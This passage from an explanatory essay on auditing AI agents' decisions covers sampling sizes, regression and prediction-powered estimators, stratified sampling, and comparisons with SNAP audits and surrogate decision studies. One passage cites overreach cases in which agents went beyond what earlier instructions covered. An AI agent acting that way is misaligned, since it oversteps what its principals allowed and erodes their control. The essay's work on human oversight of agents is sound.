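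The agent with the past choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%. With no information about the person, the model was right 65% of the time. Just two past choices worked as well as the written instructions, as long as neither was an easy choice, where one lottery was obviously better. The agent with past choices was right 99% of the time on easy pairs and about 70% on the others. A predictor's accuracy at a firm will likewise depend on how many of the decisions are easy.

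The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions from a person's choices, an agent that followed them scored 73%. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as the ones people wrote. Kinzinger and Hartmann similarly found that their twins were more accurate with the full record of someone's answers than with a written summary of it.

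Participants were poor judges of which agent predicted their choices more accurately. Excluding ties, 56% chose correctly, which is not clearly better than chance. An owner's impression that a predictor is accurate is therefore weak evidence that it is. Changing the underlying model could also change a firm's predicted approvals, even with the same information. When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, and the agent had both, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

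A three-point advantage in lotteries is not much to base a firm's policy on. Many of the new pairs were slight variations of the old ones, which probably helped the agent that had seen the earlier choices. Attitudes to risk are also unusually hard to put into words. By contrast, an owner can easily write "no refunds over $500 without a receipt", a rule that a predictor might need many past verdicts to work out. The firm can give its predictor both written rules and past verdicts, and use the spot check to find out whether either improves its predictions.

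### Delegates that hardly anyone corrects

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents speak for people in group discussions. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and then joins discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks proposals for a joint statement. At the time of the study, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

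The study has no accuracy figure because the researchers did not ask users whether each opinion was right. They measured how similar the opinions in a discussion were to one another, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone scored 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic, of which there were only 33, scored 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The agents may have been giving the language model's usual answer on a topic, although their opinions would also be similar if the users agreed with each other.

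*Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by Low and Duys, reports that users could correct anything their agent had written, but only 8 of the 91 who had an agent on the site ever revised an opinion. Low and Duys's explanation is that people don't check what their agent said when nothing important depends on it. Few users came back even when a weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Counting the 83 who revised nothing as satisfied would give 91% approval, but would include people who may never have checked. A firm's owners have more reason to complain, but they can't object to a decision they have never heard of, so an auditor should count only verdicts that someone actually gave.

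### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

People are not especially good at predicting each other's judgements either. When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask a close relative what the patient would have wanted. In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of such predictions, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives, and found that relatives were right about 68% of the time. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their relatives separately predicted the answers. A more recent review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71% for similar studies, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%.

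Even these figures can overstate predictive skill. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, relatives predicted patients' choices about stroke treatment with 76.5% agreement, but kappa was never above 0.18. In one scenario, 195 of 200 patients wanted a drug that dissolves blood clots. The relatives were right 96% of the time, but predicting yes for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. The relatives identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

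The evidence is mixed on whether relatives do better after talking to the patient about these questions. The dementia review includes a 1994 study in which relatives who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites later research suggesting that such conversations may make little difference, except that relatives are less likely to answer that they don't know. If so, the conversations make relatives more confident but little more accurate.

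The relatives' 68% and the permission model's 85% don't show whether models predict people better than families do, because the questions were too different. But the 68% suggests that knowing someone for a long time doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. A manager who has worked for the owners for twenty years may also be wrong about what they would approve of, and the auditor can spot-check the manager's predictions the same way as the model's.

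Researchers have proposed models that would help relatives make medical decisions by predicting what the patient would want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one liked the idea. The other five would not use such a model because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. Many thought the relative should still make the decision, and some worried that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care. The interviews were about whether people would accept such a model, and accuracy alone would not have settled their doubts. Low and Duys likewise accept that predicting someone's preference does not give an agent a mandate to act for them.

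### Which settings resemble an organisation's decisions

A firm's routine decisions are most like the data permissions because they are frequent, concrete and similar to one another, and the predictor can learn from the same person's earlier verdicts. An accuracy of 85% or more seems a reasonable hope for refunds and small price changes. However, the permission study tested settled preferences about imaginary requests, while the firm needs verdicts on what its agents have actually done.

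Changing a supplier or settling a complaint out of court is more like the overreach cases at Anthropic. The agent takes many steps, and whether the owner would approve often depends on what an earlier instruction was meant to cover. The approver missed 17% of such cases even though someone had already noticed each one, so a firm should expect worse results on these decisions than on refunds. The lotteries are a better guide to close calls between two reasonable options, but their participants could see every possible prize and its probability, whereas an owner judging a new supplier has to guess at much of what matters.

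Opinion surveys and psychology experiments are the least similar to judging an agent's conduct. Respondents report an attitude or react to a puzzle, with no case file to read. These studies are still useful as a warning about new kinds of decision, where the twins' 500 answers helped so little. The studies of relatives involve grave choices of a kind that a firm might face once in several years, but the patients were imagining an illness they did not have.

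None of these studies took a random sample of an organisation's actual decisions and asked its principals to judge them. The closest ones used imaginary requests or cases that people had already picked out as dangerous. Accuracy figures of 85% or 94% therefore give an owner a rough idea of what is possible on easy, repetitive decisions, but very little idea of how well a predictor will do on the firm's own decisions.

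## How many judgements are needed

No published accuracy figure can replace the firm's own, so the owners have to review enough decisions to produce one. The number depends on what they want to know and how precisely. Using the existing predictions for decisions the owners will never see can reduce the number of reviews, but at this firm only by about a fifth.

### The plain formula

If the owners would approve of a share *p* of all decisions and review a random *n* of them, the 95% margin of error is about

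margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 91.5% approval and 400 reviews, the margin is 2.7 percentage points. Rearranging the formula gives the number of reviews for a chosen margin *m*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

| Margin on the real approval rate | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| ±2.7 points | 400 |
| ±2 points | 750 |
| ±1 point | 3,000 |
| ±0.5 points | 12,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews. An auditor who has no estimate of the approval rate can assume 50%, which gives the largest sample size, about 9,600 reviews for a margin of ±1 percentage point.

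The size of the firm makes little difference to the number of reviews needed. After a correction for sampling from a finite list, a margin of error of ±1 point requires about 2,300 reviews for a firm with 10,000 decisions, 2,900 for one with 100,000, and 2,980 for one with a million.

To estimate within 10 percentage points what share of objections the predictor catches, the auditor needs a sample containing about 84 objections. At the firm's 8.5% objection rate, that takes about 1,000 reviews. An estimate within 5 points takes about 4,000 reviews. Sampling some decisions at a higher rate can reduce these numbers.

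### Adjusting for an unrepresentative draw

The firm's sample of 400 happened to contain 384 predicted approvals, or 96%, the same share as in the whole month. Suppose another sample had contained 390, and the owners had approved of 367 of those and three of the ten predicted disapprovals. Real approval in that sample would be 370 out of 400, or 92.5%. But the auditor can see that the sample's makeup favoured the firm, because 97.5% of its decisions were predicted approvals, compared with 96% for the month.

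To correct for this, the auditor needs to know how much the real approval rate differs between decisions the predictor passed and those it flagged. In this sample, the owners approved of 94.1% of the passed decisions and 30% of the flagged ones, a difference of 64.1 points. The share of passed decisions in the sample is 1.5 points too high, so the sample's approval rate is probably too high by 0.641 × 1.5, or about 1 point. Subtracting this gives a corrected rate of 91.5%.

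Survey statisticians call this the regression estimator:

corrected rate = *ȳ* + *b*(*X̄* − *x̄*)

Here *ȳ* is the average real judgement in the sample, with approval counted as 1 and disapproval as 0. The average prediction is *x̄* in the sample and *X̄* over the whole month. The slope *b* is the expected change in the judgement when the prediction goes from 0 to 1.

For any slope chosen in advance, the correction adds no bias. Random samples match the month's average prediction on average, so the term in brackets averages zero. The slope does affect how much the result varies from sample to sample. Since *X̄* is a known constant, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

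(σ*y*² − 2*b*σ*xy* + *b*²σ*x*²)/*n*

where σ*y*² and σ*x*² are the variances of judgements and predictions, and σ*xy* is their covariance, a measure of how far they move together. The variance is smallest when *b* = σ*xy*/σ*x*². Substituting that value leaves

σ*y*²(1 − *R*²)/*n*

*R*² is the squared correlation between prediction and judgement, or the share of variation in the judgements that the predictions account for. If it is zero, the plain formula applies, and if it is 1, there is no sampling error.

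In the firm's actual sample, the best slope is 0.63 and *R*² is 0.19. The estimate stays at 91.5%, because the sample already had the right share of predicted approvals, but the margin falls from 2.7 points to 2.5. Calculating the slope from the same 400 cases introduces a bias, but it is negligible in a sample of this size.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, the technique that *AutoEval Done Right* applies to testing models, has the same core. Its basic version sets the slope to 1, so the formula becomes

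corrected rate = *X̄* + (*ȳ* − *x̄*)

The auditor starts from the predictor's 96% and adds the average gap between judgement and prediction in the sample, which is −4.5 points. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, notes that survey statisticians published this formula in 1976, nearly fifty years before machine-learning researchers named it prediction-powered inference (PPI). A later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a slope estimated from the data and is the same as the regression estimator.

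The result is right on average however bad the predictor is. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), which applies the method to surveys of people, proves this in one line. If *Y* is the real judgement and *f*(*X*) the prediction, then

E[*f*(*X*)] + E[*Y* − *f*(*X*)] = E[*Y*]

Any bias in the predictions enters the first term and leaves again in the second.

A bad predictor can still make the estimate less precise. If the firm's predictor flipped a fair coin for each decision, the basic version would have a margin of 5.6 points, twice as wide as with no predictions. In the version with a fitted slope, the slope would be close to zero, so the margin would stay at about 2.7 points. With the slope fixed at 1, predictions help only if the best slope is above 0.5, and the firm's is only just above that, at 0.63.

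The guarantee also requires a random sample and a predictor that nobody has adjusted to fit that sample. Arawjo counts even informal changes as cheating, such as rewriting the predictor's instructions after reading its 23 false approvals, and recommends tuning a model on separate cases. Mozer notes that companies often update their language models without notice. If an auditor re-ran the predictions for the 400 sampled cases after an update, they would measure the new model's errors, although the old model had made the other 99,600 predictions.

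A single correction for the whole firm can also mislead owners who compare parts of it. Suppose three-quarters of decisions are refunds and the rest are price rises, and the predictor overstates approval by 2 points for refunds and 12 for price rises. Subtracting the overall correction of 4.5 points from both would understate approval of refunds by 2.5 points and overstate approval of price rises by 7.5, so the difference between them would be off by 10 points. More reviews do not shrink this error, as Mozer shows for experiments with a treatment group and a control group. The auditor has to calculate a separate correction for each type of decision, and each type needs enough reviews of its own. Arawjo suggests at least 30, and the accompanying software gives no corrected result with fewer than 15.

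### Correcting with the predictor's error rates

Another correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests, works backwards from the predictor's error rates. Let *q*₁ be the share of approvals that the predictor gets right, *q*₀ the share of disapprovals it gets right, and *p* the share of all decisions it passes. The real approval rate is then

(*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

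For the firm, this is (0.96 + 0.324 − 1)/(0.324 + 0.986 − 1), which again comes to 91.5%, but with a much wider margin of error.

| Method, with the same 400 reviews | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews alone | 91.5% | ±2.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 91.5% | ±5.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, slope of 1 | 91.5% | ±2.6 points |
| Regression estimator, slope of 0.63 | 91.5% | ±2.5 points |

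The Rogan–Gladen margin is twice as wide as the one the auditor would get by ignoring the predictor. The formula divides by 0.31, which more than triples any error in the numerator, and the estimate of *q*₀ comes from only 34 objections.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples Rogan–Gladen is less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the model makes no mistakes. They also prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no method that uses only the verdicts and predictions is more precise in large samples than prediction-powered inference with the best slope. When they simulated a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the best methods.

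They then tried the methods on real votes, in which people had compared Claude Opus 4's answers with those of three other models. Two language models predicted the votes, and each method could use only 10% of the human votes, or 41 to 49 per comparison. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which gave almost no information, 35 to 44 points with the basic version of prediction-powered inference, and 27 to 30 with the fitted slope. The plain formula, applied to the human votes alone, would have given an interval at most about 26 points wide, so even the best method showed no visible gain from predictions this weak.

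Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the auditor knows the error rates from a much larger study and has no new reviews. But those rates may no longer apply. If the firm's predictor had caught half of all objections last year and the auditor used that figure today, the formula would put real approval at 94.6%, about three points too high.

### The food-aid audits

The US government has used the regression estimator for decades to check the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which pays out about $90 billion a year to help poor households buy food. States run the programme, and each state reviews a random sample of households to see whether they received the right amount. Federal reviewers from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then review some of those cases again. The state's findings correspond to the predictions, and the federal findings correspond to the real judgements.

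The regulation, eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance*, sets the formula:

*y*′ = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*)

| Symbol | Food-aid audit | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| *y* | Average overpayment in the re-reviewed cases, according to federal reviewers | Share of the 400 that the owners approved |
| *x* | Average overpayment in the same cases, according to the state | Share of the 400 that the predictor approved |
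| *X* | Average overpayment in the state's full sample, according to the state | Share of all 100,000 that the predictor approved |
| *b* | Slope relating federal findings to state findings | Slope relating verdicts to predictions |
| *y*′ | Corrected average overpayment | Corrected approval rate |

Suppose a state finds an average overpayment of $20 in its full sample. In the cases that federal reviewers re-review, the state had found an average of $18 and the federal reviewers find $21. If the slope is 0.9, the corrected average is 21 + 0.9 × (20 − 18) = $22.80. If the average benefit is $200, the overpayment rate is 11.4%. Officials do the same for underpayments and add the two rates to get the payment error rate. The firm's predictor has assessed every decision, but the state reviews only a sample of households, so the state's *X* has a sampling error.

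Under eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling*, a state with 60,000 or more households in the programme must review at least 2,400 cases a year, or as few as 1,020 if it promises not to use the sample size to challenge the result. The smallest states review 300. In states that choose the smaller samples, federal reviewers re-review 150 to 400 cases. The minimum stops rising once a state is large, which is consistent with the plain formula. States may not replace a sampled household with another, which prevents them from swapping difficult cases for easy ones.

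If a state completes less than 98% of its required sample, the regulation adds a penalty to each of the two error rates:

penalty = 2(1 − *C*)*S*

*C* is the share of the sample that the state completed, and *S* is the standard error of the rate it found, about half the 95% margin. A state that completes 90% of its cases and has a standard error of 1 point has 0.2 points added. Counting every missing case as an error instead could add almost 10 points to the share of cases in error.

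The federal re-review changes the results. In USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025), states reported an average payment error rate of 11.02%, and the official rate after re-review was 11.68%. New Jersey's rose from 29.1% to 35.7%, while Kentucky's stayed at 7.27%. USDA charged six states and the District of Columbia a total of $102 million for that year, including $39.5 million for Pennsylvania. It can penalize a state only if, for at least the second year in a row, there is a 95% probability that the state's rate is above 105% of the national rate. This protects states from being penalized for one unlucky sample.

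A law passed in 2025 offers no such protection. From October 2027, the share of benefits that a state must pay will depend on its estimated rate, with no allowance for sampling error. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) describe the rules in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*. A state will pay nothing if its rate is below 6%, 5% of benefits if its rate is from 6% to just under 8%, 10% if it is from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or more, with a temporary exemption for the very highest rates. The two middle ranges are each 2 points wide, but a typical 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 points wide. Illinois had a rate of 9.91% in 2023. If reviewers drew its sample again, it would have a 51% chance of having to pay 10% and a 46% chance of having to pay 15%. With $4.5 billion in benefits, the difference is about $226 million a year. Bauer and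 Schanzenbach want Congress to repeal the policy, but they calculated these odds from USDA's standard errors.

The states' objections go beyond sampling error. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), from an association of state agencies, argues that with about 1,000 cases per state, a few large errors can move the rate. It also notes that reviewers have more time than the staff who made the decision, and sometimes use information those staff did not have. The same problem arises when a case file shows an owner how a decision turned out. Nine organisations of state and local officials, including the National Governors Association, asked Congress in January 2026 to delay the cost sharing until the 2030 fiscal year to give states more time to reduce their errors, but a delay would not make the estimates more precise.

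The firm could create the same problem for itself. Suppose its owners agree to suspend the agents whenever estimated approval falls below 92%. If true approval is 91.5% every month, the estimate from a sample of 400 would still be 92% or higher in about two months out of five. A fairer rule would suspend the agents only when the whole confidence interval is below 92%, but with only 400 reviews, that would seldom happen if true approval were 91.5%.

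### How few reviews the predictions allow

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the regression estimator's variance into a way to plan a study. Let *n*\* be the number of human reviews needed without predictions and *N* the number of items that the model has rated. The number of reviews needed with predictions is then

*n* = *N*/[1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1)/(1 − *R*²)]

In Kim's example, a researcher wants the precision of 200 human reviews and has a model with an *R*² of 0.7. If the model rates 2,000 items, 65 human reviews are enough. Rating more items would bring the number down further, but never below a floor of

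*n*\*(1 − *R*²)

which here is 60. However many items the model rates, the human reviews are the only evidence of how far its ratings are off.

Having the model rate more items helps most when it predicts human judgements well. Suppose the target is the precision that 100 human reviews would give without the model. Doubling the rated items from 200 to 400 cuts the human reviews needed from 33 to 25 if *R*² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1. The firm's predictor has an *R*² of 0.19 and has already rated 100,000 decisions, which reduces the reviews needed for ±1 point from 3,000 to about 2,400. Rating another million decisions would reduce that number by only about a dozen.

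Arawjo uses the same relationship to express the gain as an effective sample size. With the predictions, the firm's 400 reviews give an estimate as precise as about 496 reviews would without them. Arawjo's rule of thumb, from simulations, is that a model is worth using from an *R*² of 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2. The firm's predictor is just below 0.2. But the rule is for researchers deciding whether to run a model at all, and this firm already has the predictions, so the adjustment takes only a line of arithmetic.

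To plan the number of reviews, the auditor needs an estimate of *R*², usually from a pilot study. Kim warns that if the pilot overestimates it, the study will be too small. Even 400 reviews give a poor estimate. The firm's *R*² could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.37, so a margin of ±1 point could require anywhere from 1,900 to 2,800 reviews. Kim suggests planning with a low value. If the auditor assumed 0.4 and reviewed 1,800 decisions, but the true figure was 0.19, the margin would be ±1.2 points instead of ±1.

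Kim's formula also assumes that the human ratings are correct, and inconsistent owners reduce the possible savings. If owners' slips are random and they agree with themselves 90% of the time, each verdict has a 5.3% chance of being a slip. Even a predictor that always matched the owners' settled view would then have an *R*² of only 0.36. It could reduce the 3,000 reviews to about 1,900 at best, because nothing in the decisions can predict a random slip. The result would also still be an estimate of the verdicts the owners gave, including their slips.

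### Why 93% agreement saves so little

The predictor agrees with the owners 93% of the time but reduces the number of judgements needed by only a fifth. The estimated approval rate is uncertain because the number of objections in the sample varies by chance, and the predictor misses about two in three objections. A program that always predicts approval agrees with the owners almost as often, but its *R*² is zero because its prediction never changes.

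Agreement of 93% would be much more useful at a firm where the owners approved of half the decisions. If the predictor were equally accurate on approvals and disapprovals, its *R*² would be 0.74. A margin of ±1 point would then require about 2,500 reviews instead of 9,600.

A predictor can also be no help, even if it usually agrees with the owners. Suppose the owners object to 3.6% of decisions and the predictor flags 3.6% at random. The two would agree on 93% of decisions, and the predicted approval rate would be exactly right, but *R*² would be zero. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that such a case exists for every level of agreement that is at least 50% but below 100%. The correction can't save any reviews in such a case, because the auditor doesn't know that the predicted rate is right and needs as many reviews to find out as they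 would without the predictor.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a model's verdicts can be worth. They consider a judge model that marks each answer from another model as right or wrong, with human labels for a random subset. The aim is to estimate the second model's true score without bias. The judge's verdicts can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

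1/(1 − *R*²)

and no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best slope. They then show that *R*² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the other model is right. In that case, the judge's verdicts are worth at most a doubling of the human labels.

The limit matters for testing new AI models, which are often better than the models available to judge them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain was less than a factor of two, and often much less, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

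In the firm, the agents correspond to the model under test, and their score is the share of decisions that the owners approve. A program that always predicts approval would agree with the owners exactly that often, so the limit applies whenever the predictor agrees with them no more often than that program would.

For example, suppose the predictor caught all 34 objections in the sample but also flagged 34 good decisions. It would be wrong 34 times, as often as the program that always predicts approval, and its *R*² would be 0.45. About 1,650 of the 3,000 reviews would then still be needed, even though the predictor missed no objections.

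The firm's real predictor does not quite meet the condition, since its 93% agreement is slightly higher than the 91.5% approval, but this makes little practical difference. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit of 2/ε, where ε is the judge's number of mistakes divided by the other model's. For the firm, ε is 28/34, so the limit is 2.4, while the actual gain is a factor of 1.24.

The limit on a predictor is higher when principals object more often. For the data-permission model that Wu and colleagues tested, the same formula gives a limit of about 4, and the model's error rates imply an *R*² of about 0.45. At the firm, where objections are rarer, the same error rates would give an *R*² of only 0.23, and the factor-of-two limit would apply again.

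The auditor can slightly reduce the number of reviews needed by using the probabilities from the firm's existing predictor. When Dorner and colleagues replaced a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU with its probabilities, the gain increased in every comparison. If the auditor sorts the firm's 400 decisions into the four probability bins used earlier and uses the owners' approval rate in each bin as the prediction, *R*² rises from 0.19 to 0.26. The number of reviews needed for ±1 point then falls from about 2,400 to about 2,200.

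## Which decisions to sample more heavily

So far, every decision at the firm has had the same one-in-250 chance of being reviewed by the owners. But three-quarters of the decisions have a predicted approval above 95%, and the owners approve nearly all of those, so most of the 400 reviews go to decisions whose verdict is almost certain. The auditor can sample some kinds of decision more often than others, as long as the calculation accounts for the different rates.

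### Weighting by one over the inclusion probability

Suppose the auditor draws 200 of the 96,000 decisions that the predictor passed and 200 of the 4,000 that it flagged. A passed decision then has a one-in-480 chance of review and a flagged one a one-in-20 chance. If the owners object at the same rates as before, they will object to 12 of the passed decisions and about 138 of the flagged ones. The objection rate in the sample is then 37.5% (150 of 400), compared with a real rate of 8.5%, because flagged decisions make up half of the sample but only 4% of the month's decisions.

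To correct for this, the auditor counts each reviewed decision as many times as the number of decisions it represents, which is one over its inclusion probability:

12 × 480 + 138 × 20 = 8,520

This is 8.5% of 100,000. Horvitz and Thompson published the general method in 1952. If *y* is 1 for an objection and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the decision is included in the sample, the estimated number of objections is the sum of *y*/π over the reviewed decisions. Each decision adds *y*/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds *y*. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any inclusion probabilities above zero.

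Financial auditors follow the same rule. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), which applies in Australia and matches the international standard, requires every item to have a chance of selection. If the firm's auditor left out all 30,000 small refunds to save the owners' time, and the owners would have objected to 2% of them, the estimate would miss 600 objections. No one could tell this from the remaining sample.

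A very small chance of selection is not much better. If each small refund had a one-in-10,000 chance, the owners would see about three a month, and each objection would count as 10,000. About one month in 17, the estimated objection rate would jump by 10 percentage points, and in the other months it would be 0.6 points too low. The estimates would be right on average over many years, but no single month's estimate would be much use.

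### Neyman allocation

A stratum is a group of decisions sampled at its own rate. To divide a fixed number of reviews among strata, the auditor needs two facts about each stratum *h*. One is its share of the month's decisions, *W*ₕ. The other is the standard deviation of the owners' verdicts in it, *S*ₕ, which measures how much the verdicts vary. With *n*ₕ reviews in each stratum, the variance of the estimated approval rate is the sum over all strata of

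*W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ

One more review in a stratum lowers this variance by about *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ². If an extra review would lower the variance more in one stratum than in another, the auditor should move a review from the second to the first. At the best split, no such move helps, so *W*ₕ*S*ₕ/*n*ₕ is the same in every stratum and the number of reviews in each is proportional to *W*ₕ*S*ₕ. This is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934.

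The standard deviation of a yes-or-no verdict is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the objection rate. Owners object to 6% of the decisions that the predictor passed and 69% of those it flagged, so the standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.46. A flagged decision is about twice as uncertain, but there are 24 times as many passed ones. Multiplying each standard deviation by its group's share of all decisions (96% and 4%) gives 0.228 and 0.019. The 400 reviews should be split in that proportion, with about 370 going to passed decisions and 30 to flagged ones.

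A simple random sample would already contain about 384 and 16, so the change is small and saves the equivalent of about 13 reviews. The even split of 200 and 200 is worse than simple random sampling for this purpose, with a margin of error of 3.2 points instead of 2.7.

The best split also depends on what the owners want to know. If they want to know only how often a flag is right, all 400 reviews should go to flagged decisions. If they want to know what share of objectionable decisions the predictor catches, the best split is 342 and 58. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for several splits.

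| Passed and flagged decisions reviewed | Real approval rate | Share of objections caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 and 16 | ±2.5 | ±11 | ±23 |
| 370 and 30 | ±2.4 | ±10 | ±17 |
| 342 and 58 | ±2.5 | ±10 | ±12 |
| 300 and 100 | ±2.6 | ±10 | ±9 |
| 200 and 200 | ±3.2 | ±12 | ±6 |
| 0 and 400 | no estimate | no estimate | ±4 |

Most owners will want all three figures, and a split of 300 and 100 is a sensible compromise. It is almost as good as the best split for the first two figures and nearly halves the margin on the third.

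The middle column is also a large improvement on the simple count of 11 flagged decisions among 34 objections, which has a margin of about 16 points and would need about 1,000 reviews to reduce it to 10. Most of the improvement comes from using the total number of flagged decisions in the month, which the auditor already knows is exactly 4,000, rather than from the split. The simple count doesn't use that total, and it is imprecise partly because the number of flagged decisions in the sample varies by chance.

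### Strata based on the predicted probability

If the predictor gives probabilities, the auditor can use the four probability bins as strata. The table assumes that the month's decisions fall into the bins in the same proportions as the original sample of 400.

| Predicted probability | Decisions in the month | Standard deviation of verdicts | Reviews at equal rates | Reviews under Neyman allocation |
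|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 4,000 | 0.46 | 16 | 35 |
| 50–80% | 6,000 | 0.45 | 24 | 51 |
| 80–95% | 15,000 | 0.36 | 60 | 101 |
| Above 95% | 75,000 | 0.15 | 300 | 213 |

This split saves about 21% of the reviews, so for a margin of ±1 point on the approval rate, the firm would need about 1,700 instead of 2,200. The saving is larger than before because most decisions are now in a stratum where the verdicts hardly vary. In general, the share saved equals the variance of the strata's standard deviations divided by the average of their squares, so it is zero if the verdicts vary equally in all the strata.

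The 21% is probably a little optimistic, because it comes from the same 400 verdicts as the standard deviations. Moving 87 reviews out of the top stratum also widens the margin of error on that stratum's objection rate from about 1.7 to 2.0 points. An auditor who is mainly worried about confident mistakes may prefer to keep all 300 reviews there.

Kim calculates similar savings for studies with two groups of items. If a model's *R*² with human ratings is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, sampling the groups at different rates reduces the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%. With 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is just over 2%. The saving is greater when the model predicts the larger group well.

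A bad split can add many more reviews than a good one saves. In another of Kim's examples, two strata of 500 items each have *R*² values of 0.8 and 0.3. To reach the same precision, the best split needs 94 reviews, equal rates would need about 101 by the same formula, and a split with 150 reviews in the well-predicted stratum and 45 in the other needs 195. Equal rates are therefore a safe choice for an auditor who knows little about the strata.

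These sampling methods also work with prediction-powered inference. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) correct a model's ratings separately in each stratum. They expect this to narrow the confidence intervals when the model's accuracy varies between strata.

### Learning the sampling rates from past verdicts

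Strata are coarse because every decision in a stratum has the same chance of review. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each item its own chance, proportional to the expected standard deviation of the human verdict. A decision with a 50% chance of the owners' approval has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one with a 99% chance has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the first would be about five times as likely to go to a human.

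The spreads are unknown at the start, so the program estimates them. It first sends every item to a human with the same probability, 20% in most of the experiments, until it has at least 30 human labels. It then fits a model to those labels, predicts the spread for each new item and uses that prediction to set the item's audit probability. The program scales the probabilities to average 20% and raises any below 5% to 5%. It then randomly selects items for human review using these probabilities. It weights each label by one over its audit probability, in the final estimate and when it refits the model.

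Gao and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. They estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the voters, using the outputs of three cheaper models as a guide. The method needed about 870 human labels on average to get an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. That competitor also chose its audits adaptively, so the 21% reduction is relative to another adaptive method, not to random sampling. The two methods also calculated their intervals differently.

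In a test on synthetic data that used the same calculation throughout and varied only how cases were chosen, the learned sampling rates needed 10.4% fewer labels than equal rates. Sampling more heavily where the AI judges were undecided was about as good as equal rates, and sampling more heavily where they disagreed with one another was clearly worse. The best rates depend on how much the human verdicts vary, and a model's uncertainty can be a poor guide to that. The table for the firm therefore uses the owners' past verdicts to calculate the standard deviations. If the auditor had instead used the predictor's averages, including 99% for the top stratum, that stratum would have received only 180 reviews.

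The firm could run a simple version of this by using each month's verdicts to set the next month's rates. The auditor should set the rates before each draw, because changing them after seeing some of the verdicts would make the weights wrong. Gao and colleagues also assume that the items and the people judging them stay the same over time, and that the human labels contain no errors, so inconsistent owners would again reduce the saving.

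### How much a plain random sample can do

Researchers who test AI models have a similar problem, because running a model on every question in a benchmark is expensive. Several groups have therefore tried to find a small set of especially informative questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method had to estimate a new model's score on the whole benchmark from that model's results on at most 50 questions and the full results of many earlier models.

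One of the best methods chose the 50 questions at random and used a regression, fitted to the earlier models' results, to predict the overall score. The regression mattered far more than the choice of questions. This method's average error was 37% lower than that of averaging the 50 results. An established method that grouped similar questions and chose representatives reduced the error by 30%. Trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the most promising one reduced it by 42%, only five percentage points more than a single random set, despite the extra work.

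When the new models were better than all the earlier ones, most methods no longer did better than the plain average of a random sample, because the patterns they had learned did not hold for the new models. The one method that still did better used its predictions in much the same way as prediction-powered inference.

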